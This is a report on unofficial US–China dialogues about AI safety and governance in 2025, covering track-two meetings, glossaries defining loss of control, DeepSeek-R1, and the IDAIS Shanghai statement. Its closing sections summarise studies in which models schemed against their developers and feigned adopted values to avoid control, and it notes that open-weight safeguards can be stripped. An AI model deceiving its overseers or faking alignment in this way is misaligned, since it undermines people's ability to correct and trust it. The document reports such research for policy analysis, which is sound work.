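# Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI safety and governance in 2025

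## Unofficial dialogue and the changed setting of early 2025

In 2025 American and Chinese scientists, former officials and policy experts kept meeting to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence, although their governments held no official talks on the subject. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing ran a long series of dialogues on AI and national security. Senior computer scientists met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, connected Chinese safety researchers with foreign ones. None of the participants could make commitments on behalf of a government. The setting for these meetings changed sharply at the start of the year, when a Chinese company released a model close in capability to the best American ones and a new US administration began to undo its predecessor's AI safety policy.

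Diplomats classify such contacts by how much governments are involved. Track one dialogues are official talks between governments. Track two dialogues are unofficial, and *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) defines them as informal contact between private citizens or groups of individuals. Track 1.5 dialogues are also unofficial, but some serving officials attend.

### How a track two meeting works

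Two institutions, one in each country, usually host a dialogue. They set the agenda together, and each invites its own side's delegation. Private foundations tend to pay. According to Yaqi Li's prize essay in China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund the Brookings–Tsinghua series. Li thinks this helps explain why AI talks outlasted the political freeze. By contrast, US–China climate cooperation depended on presidents and their envoys, and it shrank when Donald Trump withdrew that support in his first term.

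*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, cites a count of eight track 1.5 or track two dialogues on AI between 2022 and spring 2024. Only two dealt specifically with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Most participants in the existing dialogues came from foreign policy or the military, and Camp and Bachman wanted more engineers and people from industry.

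Participants normally speak off the record, so nobody may later attribute their remarks to them. A retired general who expects to be quoted publicly will repeat the official position, but in private can ask how Beijing or Washington would react to an AI accident, or suggest a limit that no ministry has approved. Participants can take well-received ideas to the officials they know, and if an idea is poorly received, both governments can truthfully say that it came from private citizens.

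This deniability differs between the two sides. Chinese AI governance institutions are closer to the state than Western ones, as the China Focus essay points out. That gives Chinese participants better access at home, but it leaves their American colleagues unsure whether they are hearing a personal analysis or a government message.

The hosts decide what becomes public. Often they release only a readout, a short summary of the private meeting. Some groups go further. The Brookings–Tsinghua participants wrote a shared glossary, and IDAIS scientists sign joint statements. Because outsiders see only what both sides were willing to release, these texts are a better guide to where the two sides agree than to where they disagree.

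Some subjects are risky to discuss even in private, and Guest and Williams worry about two kinds of leak. One is proliferation, in which a participant passes on knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems. Even safety research can do this. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to steer and so safer, but also more useful to whoever owns it. The other is disclosure of how capable a country's systems already are, which a participant might reveal on purpose to build trust or let slip while discussing research priorities. Guest and Williams conclude that many subjects carry little risk of either leak, including lessons from regulation, how companies organise safety testing, possible routes to a catastrophic accident, and red lines, which are limits on behaviour or capabilities that AI systems or their developers must never cross.

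### The official record

The unofficial talks took place alongside very little official dialogue. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

Each side's account of the talks included a complaint about the other. In the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), Watson called the discussion "candid and constructive" but raised concerns over misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that China objected to US "restrictions and repression" and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) linked the Chinese objection to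 American export controls on advanced chips.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, attributes the poor result to a mismatch between the delegations. In Singer (2026), *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, he writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The official delegation list complicates this account a little. Watson named China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator among the participants, and the two leaders of the American team came from the National Security Council and the State Department. Singer may still be right about the people, since we can't tell from a ministry's name who attended or what instructions they had. His claim that the two governments wanted different conversations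 is safer.

One agreement followed in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement appears in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and in the Chinese foreign ministry's version, which the newsletter Pekingnology printed beside it in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before.

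The presidents' understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves room for AI in tasks such as early warning and planning. Some summaries describe it more broadly. Camp and Bachman, for example, describe an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Neither readout includes a way to check compliance, and only the American readout mentions the two leaders stressing the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

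Still, the Lima agreement makes the Geneva talks look somewhat more productive. Washington had made the same nuclear commitment with Britain and France in 2022, and American officials had hoped that China's agreement would be an early result of the Geneva channel. The two presidents reached that agreement six months after Geneva, and then the channel went quiet. Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year trade truce when they met in October 2025, but the meeting produced no AI framework. The two leaders did not agree to hold government talks on AI until Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

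### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The company's researchers trained it from an existing language model, DeepSeek-V3, by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good results. For mathematics and code, the program checked whether the final answer was right. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method alone raised an early version's score on a hard American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers then added rounds of training to make the answers readable and helpful.

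The natural comparison was OpenAI's o1, the leading American reasoning model at the time. Guo and colleagues took its scores from OpenAI's own reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |
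| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

"Near parity" fairly describes the results in mathematics and contest programming. The AIME difference is less than a fifth of one problem on a set of thirty. R1 was clearly behind in factual recall and in one of the two practical coding tests. On the public site Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after a correction for writing style.

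R1 was also an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. DeepSeek released it under the permissive MIT licence. By September 2025, users had downloaded it 10.9 million times from the platform Hugging Face, according to Elizabeth Gibney's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025).

R1's low cost attracted as much attention as its scores. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts training for the base model at 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The cost of turning that base into R1 became public only in September 2025. It took 147,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s, or $294,000. The total of just under $5.9 million is the rental value of the final training runs and excludes staff, the purchase of a cluster, and the earlier research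 and trial runs behind V3. In *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, Epoch AI estimates about $5.3 million for V3's main training phase, but it uses DeepSeek's own numbers, so the estimate confirms little beyond the arithmetic. Gibney puts the cost of rival models in the tens of millions of dollars.

US export controls have barred sales of the H800 to China since 2023. R1 therefore showed that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier with chips that Washington no longer allowed it to buy. The controls may still have had an effect, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with better chips. In January 2025, media reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples but conceded that the base model's training data included AI-generated text from the web.

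American models still had some lead over Chinese ones in May 2026. Singer wrote that month that the newest American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon have comparable abilities.

### The American policy turn

Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and the same day revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's main AI safety measure, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The president confirmed the date to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Biden's order had placed obligations on developers of the most powerful models and told federal agencies to lead work on international frameworks for managing AI risk, which gave American officials a standing reason to discuss it with other governments. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI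 the aim of policy and called for an action plan. Camp and Bachman note that agencies had already finished most of the tasks in Biden's order, so the revocation changed the direction of policy more than it cancelled work in progress.

On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that excessive regulation could paralyse the technology. He said he would welcome an international regulatory regime that "fosters the creation of AI technology, rather than strangles ...". But the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In the same week Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA, a coalition they presented as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

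On 3 June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Foreign partners could infer from the removal of "safety" how the administration wanted its work to be seen, though the new name did not by itself end model testing. The AI Action Plan, released on 23 July, directed agencies to promote American AI abroad and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Three days later, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by calling for consensus on balancing development and security, and announced a Chinese-led body for AI cooperation, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025).

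### Two opposite predictions

An observer in mid-2025 could have drawn either of two conclusions about unofficial dialogue from all this.

The hopeful view was that near parity would make unofficial dialogue more useful. While only American companies built the most capable models, Chinese participants could treat extreme risk as an American problem, or as a pretext for withholding chips. Once Chinese companies built such models too, both sides had the same failures to fear. The China Focus essay argues that the two countries share more of the same technical risks as their capabilities converge. Singer, writing a year after R1, thought something like this had happened. By then, Shanghai AI Lab had run its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, found the results similar to Anthropic's.

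R1's open weights add to this case. DeepSeek's own service screens conversations with a separate filter. On the company's 1,120 test questions about discrimination, crime and other everyday harms, Guo and colleagues found that R1 gave unsafe answers 8.5% of the time with the filter and 25.2% without it. Anyone in any country can download R1, run it without the filter and retrain it to weaken its remaining safeguards. The tests did not cover catastrophic misuse, but the problem also applies to more capable models, and neither government can contain it alone.

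The gloomier prediction was that near parity would make dialogue harder, because both sides would see a race. Before R1 existed, Guest and Williams had described how this could happen. When the gap between developers narrows, each has more reason to skimp on safety work, because the time it takes could let the rival gain ground. Secrets also become more valuable when a small lead matters, so participants have more to hide and their governments have more reason to distrust the meeting. It is less clear how much disclosure itself intensifies a race. Guest and Williams discuss two formal models. In one, knowing more about a rival's capabilities makes a race more dangerous. In the other, which is more recent, this is true only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. By April 2025 Camp and Bachman were describing R1 as an escalation in what people already called an AI "arms race",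 though they added that unofficial talks might serve as a stopgap if official ones lapsed.

The optimistic and pessimistic arguments could both be right, because the first is about how much the two sides need to talk and the second is mostly about whether governments will tolerate the talks and listen to what comes out of them. In that case the unofficial meetings would continue, and perhaps take up more concrete dangers, but officials in Washington would make little use of them.

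## Policy and security experts: the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and smaller channels

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held their first dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. The participants published nothing about the talks for several years. On 10 January 2025, shortly before DeepSeek released R1, some of them described the talks in a public webinar. The transcript, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), provides a baseline for judging what changed later that year.

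Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, recalled fears of an arms race. AlphaGo's victories over the best human players of the board game Go had suggested that AI was advancing fast enough to matter in war, and Washington and Beijing had very few ways to explain their intentions to each other. Meserole and his colleagues began with two countries because they thought nuclear norms had emerged between two powers before spreading to others.

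The teams meet in third countries and met online during the pandemic. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining executive, founded Minderoo, one of the two foundations that fund the series. Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, leads the American delegation. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, has taken part since the start and has said the Chinese side draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts. The team list in Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) includes two retired senior colonels, a scholar of military law and several specialists in international relations. It ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

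Meserole thought privacy and shared dinners had helped the participants trust each other. He also valued the memos each team wrote before the early rounds, explaining how it thought AI systems could fail. A government that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers has a reason to cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind. The memos made that belief harder to hold, since each team could see that the other knew about the same failures.

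Scenario exercises had a similar purpose. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, started with short hypotheticals to get people away from their talking points, and even the first set included AI and nuclear use. Later she ran games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. She wrote the accidents in these games so that nobody could tell which country had caused them. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their different choices showed what each considered most dangerous.

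Most of this work concerned weapons and war. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight. They had also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi later affirmed in Lima.

The participants differed more over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who moderated the webinar, had found his Chinese colleagues more sceptical that it would arrive soon, or at all. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar from Shanghai, agreed that the current technical path would not lead to it. But Xiao described a fierce debate within China, and her colleague Dong Ting said many Chinese experts expected breakthroughs within about five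 years.

### The rounds of 2025 and early 2026

The 12th round took place in Munich on 13–14 February 2025, a few weeks after R1's release. CISS published little about it beyond the notice for its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and exchanged definitions of nine.

They met again in Dubai on 15–16 November. According to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they mainly discussed a risk-tiering framework, which sorts AI systems or uses by how much harm they could do so that the strictest precautions apply to the most dangerous ones. Participants also tried out risk-management measures on specific cases and discussed what "loss of control" means. They ran two scenario exercises, one on national security threats from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, and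 the other on AI systems that behave inconsistently. CISS did not publish the proposed tiers or the plots of the scenarios.

The Dubai participants also discussed questions about AI and nuclear weapons that the Lima understanding had left open. CISS gave no details, but an essay by Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow on the Chinese team, gives some idea of what such a discussion might involve. In the essay, published in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, identify the risks at each step and then agree on red lines.

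The 14th round returned to Munich on 11–12 February 2026, with over 40 participants. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes an agenda close to Dubai's, covering loss of control, risk tiers and misuse by non-state actors. The agenda now included biological security as well as nuclear security, and the teams discussed alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as a way to prevent loss of control.

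This move from weapons towards the dangers of advanced AI began before R1's release. At the 11th round, in Venice in October 2024, the teams spent a whole session on advanced AI, including its catastrophic risks, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). CISS had also named terrorists and hackers as a shared concern in its April 2024 report. R1 may have made these subjects more urgent, particularly misuse by non-state actors, since anyone could download a capable model.

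The teams also met about as often as before. The 11 rounds from October 2019 to October 2024 were about six months apart on average, and the next three were a little over five months apart. That second average includes a nine-month gap between the Munich and Dubai meetings of 2025, after a year with three rounds. The gap fell in the months before the trade truce of October 2025, and Xiao had said in January that new sanctions made the dialogue harder. The trade dispute and sanctions may explain the gap, but scheduling could too, and CISS gave no reason.

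Some members also met between rounds. On 25 September 2025, during the annual gathering of world leaders at the United Nations, Minderoo invited them to a roundtable on military AI in New York. John Kerry, the former US secretary of state, gave one of the opening speeches. Xiao and David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an American member of the dialogue, then presented its results. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Attends High-Level Discussion in New York* (2025), the audience included government representatives from the United States, Britain, Kenya and Denmark. Their presence brought the event closer to track 1.5 than the regular rounds were, although CISS did not mention any Chinese officials.

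Outsiders depend mostly on CISS's readouts to learn what was discussed in each round, and these have become less detailed. After the tenth round, in Bali in June 2024, Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) named the chairs and speakers of each session, among them Anthropic's head of geopolitics and security. The Dubai readout names only Kahl and CISS's director, Da Wei, and wrongly gives Kahl's former job as deputy secretary of defense. The 2026 Munich readout names nobody. So we can't tell whether AI companies still took part, where the teams disagreed or whether anyone changed their mind.

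It is also hard to judge a meeting by the tone of its readout, because CISS reports in-depth exchanges and better understanding whatever the subject. Participants have been franker elsewhere. Xiao and Zhu wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the discussions between 2019 and 2024 had progressed haltingly. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass described "jagged" progress, with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, but these can't be identified from the readouts.

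### Parallel glossaries

The glossaries are better evidence because they record each side's own wording. Early in the dialogue, participants found they lacked shared definitions of basic terms. Xiao said they were encouraged by the five recognised nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

The Brookings and CISS teams chose a less ambitious method, in which each side starts by proposing terms. By February 2023 CISS had proposed 64 and Brookings 42. Each side then writes its own definitions, using its government's documents where it can, and the teams compare them at a meeting. They worked through the first six terms in Munich in February 2024 and discussed 23 in Bali. Each institution then publishes its own list. Brookings explained that the teams did not want a shared definition because it would have meant settling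 for the lowest common denominator. Dong Ting found the differences useful because they showed the participants where their perceptions of risk diverged.

The first glossaries appeared in August 2024 and mainly covered weapons, autonomy and military command. They treated autonomous weapons differently. Brookings (2024) used the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) followed a Chinese government paper that divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, acts without any human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that humans cannot predict. A drone that picks its own targets but can be switched off is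 therefore an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but not an unacceptable one under the Chinese criteria. Two governments could both promise to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons" while disagreeing widely about which weapons the ban covers.

In March 2025 each side published the nine terms from the Munich round. The American list covers catastrophic and existential risk, controllability and governability, intentional and unintentional escalation, strategic stability, dual-use technology and an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". Military concerns are still prominent, but several terms could apply equally to civilian systems.

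Some of the American definitions set numerical thresholds. To count as catastrophic, an event must threaten lasting harm to at least a fifth of a country's people, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. The definition of existential risk applies the same thresholds to the whole world, which is a much lower bar than the usual academic meaning of human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. These thresholds could help sort risks into tiers, but they also create odd cases. An event that harmed a fifth of the people in a very small country would count as catastrophic, while one that harmed many more people in China or the United States might not.

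The last term, "loss of control", appeared on its own. Li Qiang, a military law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the Chinese entry, dated 28 December 2025. Brookings added the American entry on 20 January 2026.

### Two definitions of loss of control

The American definition is a single sentence about whether humans can still direct or oversee an AI system. Li notes that Chinese literature had no established definition for AI, so in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) he builds one from the ordinary Chinese word and a Chinese policy document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The table gives both definitions and shows how they apply to some simple cases.

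| | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, including because it is misaligned or can deceive, improve itself or copy itself | The system fails to operate according to the objectives humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
| A fault that the operator notices and corrects | No | Yes, on a literal reading |
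| A fault that nobody can stop | Yes | Yes |
| An extremist obtains weapons knowledge from a model | Probably not | Yes, as a listed type |

An ordinary malfunction can count as loss of control under the Chinese definition but not the American one. Suppose an AI program for dispatching ambulances sends one to the wrong street because its map is out of date, and a human dispatcher notices and redirects the ambulance. Nobody has lost control under the American definition, since the dispatcher could both see the error and correct it. The Chinese definition has two conditions, either of which is enough, and this case meets the first because the program did not do what people intended. Li probably did not mean to include every software bug. His more specific category of "behavioral loss of control" involves an AI agent that leaves its planned path, with unpredictable physical consequences. But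 the general definition sets no minimum level of harm. If the program also ignored the dispatcher and kept sending ambulances to the wrong places, both definitions would apply.

Li explicitly lists the case of an extremist who asks a model how to make a chemical weapon and gets a useful answer. The example is borrowed from the governance framework, which warns that such knowledge could make existing weapons controls ineffective. In this case people lose control over dangerous knowledge, though the model may be working normally and following its user's instructions.

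For that reason the American definition probably doesn't cover the case. The extremist is directing the model successfully, and the company that runs it can still read the conversation, close the account or switch the model off. Even if the developer meant the model to refuse, it seems a stretch to say that one failed safeguard shows humans are *unable* to direct the system.

Open-weight models make the question harder. If the extremist has downloaded the model, its developer can no longer see what it does or withdraw it. The American definition refers only to "humans", without specifying which ones. If it means the developer, the extremist's case might count as loss of control, but so would every private copy of an open-weight model, even one that a student uses for homework. The American experts are unlikely to have intended this. They probably regard the extremist's case as misuse and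 reserve "loss of control" for systems that escape human direction altogether.

The Chinese team does not seem to have a uniform view either. In his 2026 essay, Sun puts loss of control among technical risks and terrorist use of AI among application risks. CISS's readout of the 14th round also mentions them separately. Li's broader usage may reflect the wording of the governance framework more than a settled position among Chinese experts. The teams were still clarifying the terminology in February 2026, after both definitions had appeared.

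The difference could matter if the two governments agreed to notify each other about loss-of-control incidents. Chinese officials using Li's definition might expect a report when a terrorist group extracted weapons knowledge from an American model. American officials might treat this as a domestic crime and send nothing, and Beijing could then suspect concealment. Both definitions cover the most alarming case, an AI system that copies itself and resists human intervention, so a first agreement could start there.

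Li also raises a legal question that is absent from the American entry. International law has two tests for whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to help organise or plan the group's military actions as well as support it, while "effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li suggests applying both tests to AI systems by analogy. A military that planned an AI system's mission but never ordered a specific strike might then meet only the first test.

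### Smaller channels

Other groups held similar talks. On 28 February 2025 the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) convened a video meeting with Americans led by Craig Mundie, a former research and strategy chief at Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. The Chinese delegation included a former ambassador to Washington, a former deputy secretary-general of China's cabinet and a senior vice president of the technology company Baidu. Participants of this rank may have given the channel better access to decision-makers than most academic exchanges have.

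The meeting's topic was current risks in AI governance and "proposed recommendations", but CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2025) contains no recommendations. It reports only a shared view that the issue deserves serious study and a willingness to keep talking, and it names none of the Americans apart from the two chairs. This channel also predates R1, since CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024) describes a meeting the previous August.

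CISS and the Carnegie Endowment discussed DeepSeek in an online dialogue on 3 April. Scott Singer explained how Americans assessed DeepSeek's capabilities and benefits, and Sam Winter-Levy, also of Carnegie, described three views within the US government on exporting AI. The participants agreed on the need to coordinate safety standards and share experience of regulation, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025). They also discussed a global mechanism to monitor the misuse of AI by non-state actors. The discussion of DeepSeek is more direct evidence of R1's influence than anything in the Brookings–CISS readouts, though it shows only that the model changed what people talked about.

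The most detailed proposals came from a dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing on 28–31 October. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, ran it with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025) shows that the previous round also covered AI, along with chips, electric vehicles and data. The organisers again published a joint text with policy recommendations and lists of delegates.

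The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) called for official talks on AI safety and security, focused on testing methods that work in both countries. The delegates thought compatible tests were a more realistic near-term goal than identical standards. They wanted both governments to promote red lines through the United Nations and to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. Because official contacts were so limited, they described unofficial talks as often the only working venue for substantive exchange, and they wanted formal links between the two kinds of talks in 2026.

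The delegates also had a language problem. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and it doesn't match the American idea of "AI security", which they took to include weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control as separate concerns. They still recommended a high-level dialogue on loss-of-control scenarios between leading AI companies and safety experts, shielded from political pressure, and considered it urgent because AI agents were developing rapidly. The text doesn't define loss of control, so companies that took up the proposal would first have to decide whether to discuss extremists using downloaded models.

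## Scientists: the Safe AI Forum and the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai

Unlike the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, the scientists who meet through IDAIS negotiate a common text, and those who accept it sign it. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, runs these meetings.

The Forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. FAR.AI arranged the first dialogue in October 2023 with the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation in Britain, as it reported in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop that meeting and later founded the Forum. FAR.AI was at first its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations on behalf of a newer project. FAR.AI announced the Forum's independence on 1 May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*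 (2025), but its *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the separation to the second half of 2024. Either way, the Shanghai meeting was the first the Forum ran as an independent body.

The Safe AI Forum describes IDAIS as its flagship programme in *Our mission*. American philanthropy funds at least part of it. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists IDAIS grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

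### From closed discussion to signed statement

Four scientists convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu.

The organisers invite a few dozen scientists and governance experts, who talk in private, draft a statement and then present it to more powerful people. At the two-day meeting in Beijing in 2024, the scientists spent the first day comparing research agendas and possible regulations. On the second, they met senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

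Participants don't have to sign the statements, and only some of the more than 20 people at the first dialogue did, according to Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR (2023). The organisers also choose whom to invite. An IDAIS "consensus" therefore shows that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a text about extreme risk, but it is poor evidence of how many of their colleagues share that worry.

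The earlier meetings each produced a statement:

- At Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, the scientists called for coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance.
- In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines for AI development.
- In Venice in September 2024, they proposed ways for states to enforce those red lines and called AI safety a "global public good".

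### The Shanghai statement

The fourth dialogue ran in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference opened there. The US government published its AI Action Plan on the second day. The Forum co-hosted the dialogue with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Russell and Yao attended, along with the Nobel Prize and Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, the laboratory's director Zhou Bowen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Bengio took part remotely.

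They discussed AI deception, in which a system misleads its developers about what it is doing or can do, and the possibility of such a system escaping human control. In their statement, they made three demands, which IDAIS summarises on its website.

Developers of advanced models should have to provide safety assurance through rigorous evaluation, red-teaming (attacking their own systems to find weaknesses) and monitoring before and after release.

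The scientists at the Shanghai meeting said that governments should agree on red lines for actions that AI must never take, and that an international body should coordinate the standards and check compliance with them. They wanted the red lines to be verifiable, since neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to accept the other's word.

The last demand is for research into systems that are safe by design, rather than patched after developers build them. Yao gave a reason for this in an interview during the conference, when he told Jin (2025) that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (*AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). Computer scientists can often prove that a sorting program will always sort correctly, but they have no comparable proof that a large language model will follow its operator's instructions.

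### What changed from Beijing and Venice

Most of this was familiar. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, had already asked for safety assurance in more detail. It proposed requiring developers whose models passed certain capability thresholds to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community, for independent auditors to check. It also called for research into verification methods that would eventually let states check each other's claims.

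The red lines date from the Beijing meeting. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently deceive their designers or regulators about any of these dangers. It also asks developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Six months later in Venice, the scientists asked only for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending.

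The Beijing red lines mostly restrict what a system is able to do, whereas the Shanghai demand concerns how it behaves. Testers can look for a forbidden ability before release, but forbidden behaviour may appear only later, in a situation they didn't anticipate. A behavioural red line therefore depends more on monitoring after release, but it remains meaningful once models have acquired the ability in question.

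In their 2024 statements, the scientists described dangers that might arrive, perhaps soon. The larger change in Shanghai was that they wrote that some present systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identified this sentence as the main departure from earlier statements and read it as a sign of greater urgency. However, the scientists still placed escape from human control in the future.

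A system that can undermine its makers' safety efforts comes close to crossing one of the Beijing red lines, which the scientists had proposed only 16 months earlier. That red line concerns systems that consistently deceive their makers, which such a system may not yet do.

In *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, published on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Gu (2025) described the change differently, writing that the Beijing statement was aimed especially at preventing abuse of the technology, while the Shanghai one concerned alignment and control. This overstates the contrast, because only the Beijing red line on weapons is chiefly about people misusing AI. The other four red lines concern what a system might do by itself.

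### Do tests show a propensity?

The statement supports its claim with examples and case studies of AI systems deceiving their developers or resisting control. Whether this evidence shows a propensity depends on what the word means. A system has a capability if it can do something when a tester sets up the right conditions, and a propensity if it tends to do that thing when it could do otherwise.

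Two well-known experiments from December 2024 illustrate the problem. The Institute for Law & AI describes how Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, found that models schemed against their developers when some of the test instructions nudged them towards it. Without the nudges, the models still showed all the same kinds of scheming, but less often. In the other experiment, Anthropic researchers found that some models pretended to have adopted the values their developers wanted, in order to avoid human control.

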